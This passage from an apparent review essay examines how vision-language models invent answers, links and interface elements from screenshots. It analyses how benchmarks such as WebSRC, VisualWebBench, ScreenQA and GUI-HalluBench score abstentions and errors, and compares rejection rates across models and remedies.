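The result doesn't show that the model's own text caused the errors. On one of the two photograph collections, the share of attention on the user's request detected invented objects almost as well as the share on the model's own text, and even the share on the token that marks the start of the input came close. The score also tends to be higher for later words, because more text comes before them.

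The method is even less useful for short answers. If a model replies with just "Ana Torres", the first token has a score of zero because nothing comes before it. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) says the method could eventually be used on documents and diagrams, but that it still needs testing on question answering.

### The model reads the words but links them wrongly

A reader can tell that Ana Ruiz wrote the article only from her name's position under the headline. The words "transport chief" after Torres's name identify her as an official. A model has to make the same connections from its visual tokens. If the software cuts the page into tiles, the headline and byline can end up in different tiles, and the model has to connect them. A model that chooses the most prominent name may give Torres as the author if the article mentions her several times.

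The font study described earlier found a related mistake, in which models correctly read the name of a font but reported it as the font the text was set in. Benkirane and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about layout. They asked GPT-5-mini about infographics, where position often carries meaning, and compared its answers from the image with its answers from extracted text.

| What GPT-5-mini worked from | Replies containing the right answer |
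|---|---|
| The image | 78.5% |
| Text extracted by Microsoft's Azure service | 75.4% |
| Its own transcript | 71.1% |
| Text extracted by the better of two Mistral systems | 36.8% |

They attribute the weaker results from transcripts to the loss of visual and spatial cues. But with good text extraction, transcripts scored only about 3 points lower than images, and the difference between the Azure and Mistral systems was far larger. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from how much text each system captured. The scoring may also have favoured images, because replies based on them tended to be longer. Under this scoring, a reply that mentioned both Anas without choosing between them would count as correct.

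A direct test would keep the words on the page the same but change their roles. An experimenter could swap the two names, so that Ana Torres is in the byline and Ana Ruiz is quoted as the transport chief, then ask again who wrote the article. A model that links names to roles correctly would change its answer, while one that picks the name that appears more often might not. Asking the model to transcribe the byline would also show whether it had read the name. Misreading the layout could also lead a model to name elements that aren't there, but that is easier to study with tests of links and buttons.

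### Training and scoring reward an answer

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that thinks it has a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right, p, satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

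Tom's Guide's *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times* recounts OpenAI researchers' argument that tests with no penalty for wrong answers teach models to guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about half the questions unanswered. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

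During training, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 tasks that were impossible or lacked something essential, such as an image, and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't complete them. This may explain much of the fall in confident answers about missing images, from 86.7% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5, but the two models differed in other ways. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or badly posed. GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

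#### A controlled training experiment

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a more precise version of the argument. Ordinary training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the reference answer. They show that the best possible model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model that uses them, if the question already gives most of the answer away. The difference is

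I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V is the image and Q is the question. This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Ordinary training examples also always come with the right image, so the model never learns what to do without it.

Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized model, on different mixtures of examples. The images ranged from medical scans to documents and video frames. For evaluation, they paired each question in turn with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind.

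| Training examples | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | Wrong abstentions on right images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 2% |
| Right images only | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 61% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and wrong images | 6% | 22% |

The model learned to decline only in the situations its training covered. Training only on questions with answers made it respond to almost everything. Training with blank images taught it to decline every test question with a blank image, but it still answered about 92% of the questions paired with the wrong image.

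A check against human labels showed that the judge model was too strict, so the true rates of unsupported answers are probably lower. The humans ranked the five versions they checked in the same order as the judge model did. Even without further training, instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 90%.

The example page is a different problem because the screenshot is the right one and only the contact link is missing. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure how often their models invent an answer in that situation. They also didn't test any small models, although the rate for the original Qwen2.5-VL models was higher at smaller sizes.

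As the correct images became blurrier, a model trained to decline went from abstaining on 22% of them to abstaining on 75%. It could apparently detect that an image was hard to read, and its new training made it more likely to decline when that happened.

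## What do tests of web-page question answering measure?

Some small models score above 90 out of 100 on a test of web-page questions. These scores measure how often a model is right, but give much less information about its wrong answers. A model may lose as many points for admitting it can't find a contact link as for inventing one.

### How the tests are built

*WebSRC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the earliest of the main tests, has 400,498 questions about 6,447 pages from 70 websites. Annotators wrote only 460 distinct questions, such as one asking for a car's engine specification. Crowd workers reworded these, and software then reused them on every page with the same layout. Every answer is yes, no or text in the screenshot, and 87% are no longer than three words.

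WebSRC leaves out much of what makes a web page difficult. Each image shows only a hand-picked section, such as a table or a list of a product's features. Chen and colleagues excluded advertisements and navigation tabs because these would add noise, and they avoided sites with long passages of text. They would probably have skipped the example page, which has an article and a menu. Every question also has an answer in the image, so a model never needs to abstain.

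*VisualWebBench* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of the page. Its 1,534 items use 1,280-pixel-wide screenshots from 139 websites. Only 314 items are open questions about a page, a task called WebQA. Annotators had to write questions that need some reasoning but have precise, objective answers. The other six tasks include writing a caption, copying out a heading and picking out an element from a description.

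*ScreenQA* (Hsiao, Zubach and colleagues, 2025) uses phone screens, but it includes unanswerable questions. It has about 86,000 questions on 35,352 Android screenshots. For roughly 10% of the questions, at least one annotator found no answer on the screen. Annotators wrote about 5,000 questions to be related to the screen but unanswerable from it. One asks for the date of version 1.3.1 of an app when the screen doesn't give it. The correct reply is `<no answer>`.

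Three annotators answered each question in ScreenQA's test set, and a reply gets the best mark it would earn against any of their answers. The overall score is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ m(Aᵢ, Gᵢⱼ)

where N is the number of questions, Aᵢ is the model's answer to question i, Gᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer and m is the marking rule. This helps a model that writes a date in an unusual format. But if one annotator found an answer and another found none, the answer and the abstention both get full marks.

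*WebMMU* (2025) comes closer to what people ask about web pages. It has 6,102 questions in English, Spanish, German and French, mostly about full-page screenshots. Some ask for basic information such as a page's title, and others require several steps, such as adding up prices. A third group is about actions, for example "Where would a user click to access their saved items?" For these, the model must usually name the element and give its coordinates.

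*Benchmarking MLLM-Based Web Understanding* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebRSSBench, which has 3,799 questions about pages from 729 websites. Few of the questions ask for facts stated on the page. In one of its eight tasks, the model explains what a button does, before and after small changes to the button's label. The researchers collected the answers of all 12 models they tested and used the one closest in meaning to the rest as the reference, instead of an answer written by a person. If most models share the same wrong idea of what a button does, the reference will be wrong too.

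In another WebRSSBench task, models must find buttons with serious consequences, such as deleting an account. Every page in the task has such a button, and the score is the share of them that the model finds, so a model that flagged every button would score 100%. The mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.1% and GPT-5 scored 71.1%, but the smaller model may have scored higher only because it flagged more buttons. The scores of all 12 models are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the task has only about 45 pages.

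### Can a model invent a destination?

VisualWebBench's action-prediction task is the closest of these tests to asking where a link leads. The model receives eight lettered page titles and a screenshot with a red box around one element. It must choose the title of the page that opens when someone clicks that element. On the example page, the box might mark Subscribe, and the options might include "Subscription offers", "Sport" and "Culture".

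Liu, Song and colleagues made the 281 items by using software to click every clickable element on a page and save the title of each page that opened. The seven wrong options are the titles of pages opened by other elements on the same page. The test leaves out clicks that didn't change the title.

A model that replies with one of the eight letters can't invent a destination, because all eight pages exist and the site links to them. A wrong answer can only attach a real destination to the wrong link. The model also can't reply that the screenshot doesn't show where the link goes. The score therefore measures how well a model matches a label to a title when the correct title is known to be among the options.

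In 2024, models' scores on this task varied widely. Yi-VL-6B, the only small model of stated size in the results, scored 13.9%, close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing. LLaVA-1.6 scored 30.6% with 7 billion parameters, 48.4% with 13 billion and 74.0% with 34 billion.

On another VisualWebBench task, scores depended heavily on the answer format. GPT-4V matched a description to the right element 67.5% of the time when it could choose among eight boxes, but only 1.5% of the time when it had to give the element's position itself. SeeClick, a model trained to give positions, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 9.9% with boxes and 70.0% without. Scores on the eight-option link task may be similarly poor predictors of what models write when they have no options.

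An open version of the task would keep the red box, remove the titles and ask where the link leads. Graders could count how many replies name a specific page, how many say only what the label implies, and how many say that the screenshot doesn't show the destination. They could also use the saved titles to check which specific guesses were right, although a correct guess would still be ungrounded.

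### How different rules mark the same answer

Suppose a test asks who wrote the article on the example page, and the reference answer is "Ana Ruiz". Exact match gives a point only if the reply is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, P, the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, with recall, R, the share of the reference's words that are in the reply:

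F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Ana Ruiz", the answer "Ana Torres" shares one of its two words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. "The author is not clear" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

The table compares these rules with multiple choice, assuming all the options are names, and with a judge model that scores each answer 0 or 1.

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Multiple choice | Judge model |
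|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Ruiz" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Ana Torres" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "The author of the article is Ana Ruiz" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "Ana Ruiz, the paper's transport correspondent" | 0 | 0.57 | 1, with no place for the job title | 0 or 1 |
| "The author is not clear" | 0 | 0 | Not an option | 0 |

The full sentence is correct but gets the same F1 as the wrong name, because only two of its six words, not counting "the", are in the reference. The answer with the invented job title scores slightly higher than the full sentence.

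Three very different models could therefore all average 0.5 on questions like this. One always gets only the surname wrong, another is always right but answers in full sentences, and the third gives the right name half the time and otherwise answers that the author is unclear. These cases are extreme, because most wrong names share no words with the right one. "Maria Torres", for example, would get 0, the same as answering that the author is unclear. Asking for short answers also reduces the penalty for full sentences.

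A judge model can mark the full sentence as correct. WebMMU uses GPT-4o as its judge, with instructions to give 1 only if the reply fully matches the reference and has no factual errors. The prompt includes the question, the reply and the reference, but not the screenshot, so the judge can't check whether Ana Ruiz is the transport correspondent and might accept or reject that detail. People agreed with the judge on 89% of a sample of 100 answers.

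The main tests use these rules:

| Test | What the model writes | Marking rule |
|---|---|---|
| WebSRC | A few words, yes or no | Exact match and F1 |
| VisualWebBench, WebQA | A short answer | F1 |
| VisualWebBench, action prediction | A letter | Share of right choices |
| ScreenQA, short answers | A few words or the no-answer phrase | Exact match and F1 |
| ScreenQA, long answers | A full sentence | ROUGE |
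| WebMMU | A free-form answer, often with coordinates for action questions | Judge model, 0 or 1 |
| WebRSSBench | Depends on the task | Share right, share found, or similarity to a reference |

According to *Hierarchical Multimodal Pre-training for Visually Rich Webpage Understanding* (2024), WebSRC originally had a third measure, the path overlap score. This score compares the positions of the answer and the reference in the page's code, so it doesn't suit a model that sees only a screenshot. *MP-GUI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports only F1 for WebSRC.

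ROUGE can give a wrong name an even higher score than F1 gives "Ana Torres". One version, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the reply is "Ana Torres wrote the article" and the reference is "Ana Ruiz wrote the article", they share four of their five words, so the wrong answer gets 0.8.

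ScreenQA uses the fixed phrase "no answer" for abstentions. "The screenshot does not show the date" has no words in common with that phrase, so a model that correctly abstains this way gets 0 unless the software first converts its reply to "no answer".

### Scores of small models

Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite* runs many of these tests with the same software. The announcement counts 13 benchmarks, although its table lists 14. Most are about clicking or completing tasks, but four test how well a model understands what is on the screen:

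- WebSRC, with 52,000 samples
- ScreenQA-Complex, with 11,800, which adds counting, arithmetic and comparisons
- ScreenQA-Short, with 8,400
- VisualWebBench, with 1,500

An average over these samples would mostly reflect WebSRC, which has about 35 times as many samples as VisualWebBench. ScreenSuite gives models only the screenshot, not the page's code. Hugging Face ran it on GPT-4o, two mid-sized interface models and the Qwen2.5-VL family from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and reports that the scores generally agree with those from other sources.

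H Company's *Holo1.5* (2025) announced a family of models for operating computers. The company published scores on the same four tests for its own models and several others, including Qwen2.5-VL. It built Holo1.5-3B by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B further on interface data.

| Model | VisualWebBench | WebSRC | ScreenQA-Short | ScreenQA-Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.0 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 76.0 |
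| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.3 | 97.0 | 87.9 | 83.2 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 78.5 | 94.8 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 82.6 | 95.9 | 91.0 | 83.2 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 83.8 | 97.2 | 91.9 | 87.1 |

Model size affects scores much more on some tests than on others. Qwen2.5-VL scores 18 points higher on VisualWebBench with 72 billion parameters than with 3 billion, but only 4 points higher on WebSRC and 2 on ScreenQA-Short. Training can matter more than size. Holo1.5-3B scores higher on VisualWebBench than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times its size.

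VisualWebBench scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark mixes very different tasks. The 20-point gap between the two 3B models could come from better answers, better captions or more accurate location of elements. The set-up may also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 58.9 in H Company's table, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 65.8 in the original VisualWebBench results. Claude is unlikely to have got worse at reading web pages, so part of the difference probably comes from the prompts or the marking.

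#### The effect of resolution

Hsiao and colleagues trained small models on ScreenQA and then tested them. ScreenAI scored an F1 of 60.6 with 670 million parameters and 94.6 with 5 billion. They also trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, each for a different image size. The web-page scores in this table come from versions trained on both ScreenQA and scanned documents.

| Image size in pixels | F1 on phone screens (ScreenQA) | F1 on web pages (VisualWebBench WebQA) |
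|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 83.9 | 21.5 |
| 448 × 448 | 92.2 | 49.1 |
| 896 × 896 | 93.2 | 58.7 |

Using the smallest images lowers the model's score by about 9 points on phone screens and by 37 on web pages, probably because web pages have more and smaller text. The model also had no training on web-page questions. The drop on web pages is good evidence that lost detail causes many of a small model's errors there, but it doesn't show what those errors were, because F1 doesn't distinguish an invented name from a vague reply.

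#### WebMMU

WebMMU is much harder for small models than WebSRC. These are the percentages of English questions that models answered correctly:

| Model | General questions | Multi-step reasoning | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision (4 billion) | 15.7 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.4 | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.4 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.8 | 43.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 4.9 |

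WebMMU's action questions are the most relevant to invented navigation targets, but low scores on them don't mean that models usually name links that aren't there. The judge also rejects answers that name the right link without the required coordinates, and these rejections caused most of its disagreements with people. OpenAI's o1 does far better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the other two kinds of question, so o1's 4.9% on action questions probably reflects trouble with coordinates. If a newspaper site's menu has a Contact item, "choose Contact in the menu" would satisfy someone asking how to contact the newspaper, but WebMMU could give that answer the same 0 as one that invented the item.

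#### Similar scores, different errors

*EvoGUI* (2026), a benchmark about how interfaces change from one state to the next, includes newer small models among those it tests. In one task, models identify an action as clicking, typing or selecting. The benchmark shows how much a single accuracy score can hide, although it isn't a question-answering test.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Clicks identified | Typing identified | Selections identified |
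|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.3% | 56.4% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 49.6% | 96.5% | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-4B have overall scores less than one point apart, but Qwen3.5-0.8B seems to answer "click" almost regardless of what happened, while Gemma-3-4B distinguishes the actions to some extent. Two models that both score 58 on VisualWebBench could differ just as much. Web-page tests could include a similar breakdown, with separate counts of invented links, misattributed names, hedged non-answers and wrong abstentions.

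### How much can a model score without the screenshot?

An image-removed test measures how many points a model can earn from the wording of the questions. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, removes the image and keeps the prompt and marking rules the same. It also runs the reverse test, removing the question and keeping the image. In multiple-choice tasks the model still sees the options, so the reverse test can reveal options that look right whatever the question is.

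A model's score on a web-page benchmark without the screenshot would depend heavily on the question format. Random guessing would get about half of WebSRC's yes/no questions right if the two answers were equally common. It would get 12.5% on VisualWebBench's action prediction, since the red box is part of the missing image. Open questions would be much harder to guess, and a model would be very unlikely to come up with a name like Ana Ruiz.

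*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that images improve accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 4,751 questions with and without images. The images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which has open questions about document images, but by only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM.

A tester also has to decide how to count empty replies. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. The comparison leaves these cases out, so GPT-5.5's figures rest on only 805 questions, which may not be typical. An empty reply might mean that the model declined to guess or that it reached its 128-token limit.

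The closest published tests on interfaces use tasks other than web-page question answering. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested the mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 994 element-location tasks with altered images.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right screenshot | 22.0% |
| The right screenshot, heavily blurred | 16.7% |
| A screenshot from another task | 14.8% |
| A blank image | 6.5% |

*GUI-Primitives* treats the drops as evidence that the model can't solve the tasks without the right screenshot. But the model kept two-thirds of its score when given a wrong screenshot. Many interfaces have similar layouts, so it may often have guessed an element's position from where such elements usually are. A blank image wouldn't reveal this guessing as clearly, because it gives the model no layout. A web-page test should therefore include screenshots of other pages as well as blank images.

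*EvoGUI* replaced its screenshots with black images for Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model than those in the table above. Accuracy fell by about 75% on one task but by only about 26% on the task of identifying actions, where "click" is often the correct answer.

Some tests remove the image but keep the text that was in it. In *WebForge* (2026), which tested agents on browser tasks, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 75.9% to 59.2% without screenshots. Models that accept only text completed about half of the tasks, so they presumably received the page in some written form. When Hsiao and colleagues replaced ScreenQA's images with their text, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 fell from 86.4 to 72.5. These tests measure how much an image adds to the text, but not how much a model can guess without either.

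None of these runs tested a small model on open questions about web pages. VisualWebBench's WebQA would be a practical place to start, since it has only 314 questions. The tester should read the replies as well as score them, because frontier models often describe images they never received. An invented author name and "I can't see a screenshot" would both get an F1 score of 0. On ScreenQA, a model that gave the no-answer phrase every time would score about 10%, which could be mistaken for successful guessing from the score alone.

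## How often do models point to links and buttons that are not there?

In published results, models asked to locate an element that isn't on the screen return coordinates for it anywhere from about a fifth of the time to every time, depending on the model and the test. In these tests, a model gets a screenshot and a description of an element and must give the element's coordinates, but some of the descriptions match nothing on the screen. Question-answering scores are a less direct measure because they rarely separate an invented link from other wrong answers.

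### GUI-HalluBench

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, a CVPR 2026 paper by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, presents the most detailed test. Its benchmark, GUI-HalluBench, has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese cases drawn from about 5,000 screens. Of those screens, 42% were from phones, 32% from the web and 26% from desktop software.

In about 60% of the cases, the requested element doesn't exist, such as a "Bus Ticket" icon on a screen without one. In the other 40%, the requested element is real but has a lookalike, such as a "Tennis" icon on a screen that also has "Table Tennis". A request for the contact link on the example page would fall in the first group.

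GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max proposed the cases, a person chose among the proposals, and three more people checked each choice. Some cases are still debatable. In one, the element supposedly absent from a phone's control panel was a "Security Lock" icon, but the panel already had a lock icon, probably for screen rotation. A model that points to that icon may have misinterpreted the request rather than hallucinated an element. Helping to propose the cases may also have affected the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which were both tested.

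The benchmark has a separate measure for each kind of case:

rejection rate = absent elements declined / absent elements requested

location accuracy = lookalike cases located correctly / lookalike cases

A reply counts as declining if it contains no coordinates and indicates that the element is missing or can't be found. Software searches for typical phrases, and a judge model decides unclear cases. The overall score is the average of both measures in both languages.

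| Model | Absent elements declined, English | Absent elements declined, Chinese | Location accuracy with lookalikes, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 71.6% | 70.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 67.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | 66.7% | 65.9% | 48.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 66.4% | 58.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 62.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| JEDI-7B | 43.5% | 39.1% | 63.3% |
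| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% | 38.1% | 50.8% |
| SeeClick (9.6 billion) | 25.1% | 22.8% | 38.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the best mid-sized model at declining, therefore gave a position for nearly a third of the absent elements in English.

### Do the paper's conclusions hold?

The prompt makes all these rates harder to interpret. It includes the instruction "the output must be only [x1,y1,x2,y2]", so a model can reply "no such icon" only by disobeying the prompt. The rejection rate therefore depends on how often models break the required format as well as how often they detect that the element is missing. An illustration in the paper shows "No such icon" as the expected answer, but to a looser question than the stated prompt.

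Zhang and colleagues conclude that closed models lead in neither of the benchmark's two main tasks, reading the screen and resisting hallucination, which is true of the overall scores. Gemini 2.0, a closed model, does have the highest rejection rate of any unmodified model in both languages, but its overall score is lower because it does worse with lookalikes. Its lead in rejection is only 0.4 points in Chinese, and its 4-point lead in English could be due to chance, since there are about 600 absent elements in each language.

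Models trained specifically to locate elements tend to decline requests for absent elements least often. JEDI-7B located lookalikes slightly more accurately than Qwen3-VL-8B but declined far fewer requests for absent elements. Such training usually rewards giving a position for every request, which may lead a model to treat every requested element as present. GUI-Owl-7B and GUI-Actor-7B, which are also location models, are exceptions. Each declined 62.5% of these requests in English.

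The paper also reports that models that did better on a screen-reading task generally had higher overall scores for resisting hallucination. In this task, models had to list every element with its position. A listed element counted as found if the area its box shared with a real element's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

Only 11 unmodified models have results for both tasks, and none of those with a published size has fewer than 7 billion parameters. Across those 11 models, the rank correlation between average reading score and overall hallucination score is 0.80, where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. The correlation is much weaker for absent elements alone, at 0.33 between reading score and the English rejection rate. GPT-4o, for example, was second worst at reading but second best at declining when the element was absent.

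The published breakdown by platform looks unreliable. It lists Qwen3-VL-8B at 67.8% on web screens, 62.2% on desktop screens and 58.1% on phones. These figures are the same as the model's English rejection rate, English location accuracy and average reading score, respectively. The web figures for GPT-4o and Claude also match their English rejection rates. Some numbers were probably copied into the wrong table, so the breakdown is poor evidence that models do better on web pages.

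### What do the two remedies reveal about the cause?

If models point to absent elements because they haven't read the screen properly, making them read it first should help. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model to list all elements with their coordinates before locating the requested one. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's English rejection rate rose from 67.8% to 68.5%, which means it rejected about four more of the 600 absent elements. Its location accuracy with lookalikes rose more, from 62.2% to 65.3%.

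In English, all four models improved more on lookalikes than on rejection, although the paper describes the benefit of listing as particularly evident in the rejection rates. The prompt still ends with an instruction to give only coordinates. A model that follows this literally can neither write out the list nor decline, so the test may understate how much listing could help.

Further training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 absent-element and lookalike cases, 20,000 screens with all their elements listed, and about 1.2 million examples from public datasets. Its English rejection rate rose to 74.3%. They do not report results for a version trained without the absent-element and lookalike cases, so part of the gain may have come from the rest of the data.

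The results for InternVL3.5-8B give a better idea of how much reading matters. After the same training, the share of its listed elements that matched real ones rose from 20.4% to 58.2% on English screens. Its location accuracy with lookalikes rose by 10 points, but its rejection rate rose by only 4 points. Better reading seems to help a model choose between similar elements more than it helps it reject missing ones.

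### Tests that give the model a way to decline

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on web, phone and desktop screens in the benchmark *VenusBench-GD*. Their prompt allows the answer [-1,-1] when a request is infeasible. Of the 6,166 cases, 900 ask for absent elements. They made these by changing a detail in a valid request, such as asking for a blue circular icon in the upper right corner when the icon is in the upper left.

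*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSWorld-G, a test on desktop screens. Of its 564 cases, 54 are infeasible, such as a request to open Firefox when the screen shows no trace of it. Each infeasible case changes the rejection rate by almost 2 points.

The same models get very different rejection rates on the three tests. The GUI-HalluBench and VenusBench-GD figures are for English requests.

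| Model | GUI-HalluBench | VenusBench-GD | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 43.0% | Not listed |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 63.8% | Not listed |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 16.7% | Not listed |
| JEDI-7B | 43.5% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aguvis-7B | 38.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 34.7% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

Surprisingly, models declined more often on GUI-HalluBench than on VenusBench-GD, even though GUI-HalluBench's prompt forbids declining. This may be partly because VenusBench-GD accepts only the prescribed form of refusal, whereas GUI-HalluBench accepts any clear wording. VenusBench-GD also used each model's recommended prompt format, so the option to refuse may have been worded differently for some models. The absent elements differ too. If a user asks for an icon in the wrong corner and the model points to the real one, VenusBench-GD counts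 that as a failure, although the user might be happy with it.

In all three tests, training models to locate interface elements did little to make them decline when an element was missing, unless the training included suitable examples. On VenusBench-GD, 13 of the 18 interface models never declined in English. These included the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Holo1.5, although the smaller Holo1.5-3B did very well on web-page benchmarks.

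An overall score can hide how often a model points to links and buttons that are not there. A model that never declined could still score 85% on VenusBench-GD and 90% on OSWorld-G. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a VenusBench-GD score of 77.1% for its 9-billion-parameter model, so that score doesn't show how often the model declines. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports that UI-TARS-1.5-7B averages 64.2% on a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions, even though its rejection rate is zero.

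### Results for small models

These tests include few small models, and their refusal rates range from zero to some of the highest in any test.

| Small model | Screens | Absent or infeasible requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Desktop | 0.0% |
| JEDI-3B | Desktop | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Web, phone and desktop | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Phone, no reminder to check | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Phone, with a reminder to check | 28.4% |
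| UI-Venus-1.5-2B | Apparently web, phone and desktop | 76.3% |

JEDI-3B declined only 4 of OSWorld-G's 54 infeasible requests, although its training data included more than 2.6 million examples of when to decline. Xie and colleagues made those examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. A model can learn to reject such a pair by noticing that the whole screen is wrong, which doesn't help when one icon is missing from an otherwise suitable screen. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a mid-sized model on blank images. It still answered most questions paired with the wrong image.

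*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more successful approach, in which models were trained to return [-1,-1] when the requested element wasn't in the image. The 2-billion-parameter version declined 76.3% of requests for absent elements, compared with 61.6% for the 8-billion version, apparently on VenusBench-GD. MAI-UI-2B, another small model for locating elements, declined none in the same comparison. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) leaves that model's refusal score on OSWorld-G blank.

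Small models can decline to point to elements that are not there, and larger models don't always decline more often. On VenusBench-GD, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL declined 31.6% of requests for absent elements, the 8-billion version 63.8% and the 30-billion version 25.6%.

The phone results come from *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026). In 874 of its test cases, the model should stop the task, for example because it was told to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. Qwen3-VL-4B stopped in 6.6% of these cases, and GPT-5 in only 1.1%. A reminder to check whether the request was feasible raised these rates to 28.4% and 48.4%. The reminder hardly affected performance on valid tasks, where Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate fell from 75.0% to 73.4%.

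Huang and colleagues observed two ways of failing. Some models acted without checking the request, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. The second failure suggests that a model can have the relevant information and not use it. To exploit this, the researchers measured how a model's activations differed between valid and conflicting requests. When the activations resembled those for a conflict, they pushed the model towards stopping:

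h′ = h + αv, if cos(h, d) > θ

Here h is the activations, d is the direction that distinguishes conflicts from valid requests, θ is a threshold, v is the direction associated with stopping, and α sets the strength of the change. The software checks for a conflict at one layer and makes the change at others. Together with the reminder, this raised Qwen3-VL-4B's stopping rate to 50.2%, but its success on valid tasks fell to 70.4%. The model's activations evidently carried some information about conflicts that had not affected its actions.

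### How often do models wrongly decline?

A model that declined every request would have a rejection rate of 100%, so the rate means little unless one also knows how often the model declines requests for elements that are present. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, on OSWorld-G. The model declined 38.9% of the infeasible requests when it had to locate elements directly. When the researchers first asked it to reason about whether the request was possible, it declined 68.5% of the infeasible requests and 3.3% of the feasible ones.

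Another configuration caught 78.0% of the infeasible requests but wrongly declined 5.3% of the feasible ones. On OSWorld-G, that means it would catch about five more absent elements but wrongly refuse about ten more requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users ask for things that aren't there and how much harm a wrong click does. Judging how well UI-Venus-1.5-2B detects absent elements requires its wrong-refusal rate as well as its 76.3%.

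### Near misses and real mistakes

Wrong coordinates don't always mean that a model has imagined an element. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* uses distance to separate its three kinds of location error. The researchers placed icons at random on Windows wallpapers and recorded every icon's position. They classified each reply with these rules, where τ is a distance threshold:

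- Correct: the point is inside the target's box.
- Biased: the point is outside the box but within τ of it.
- Misleading: the point is farther away but within τ of another icon.
- Confusion: the point is near no icon.

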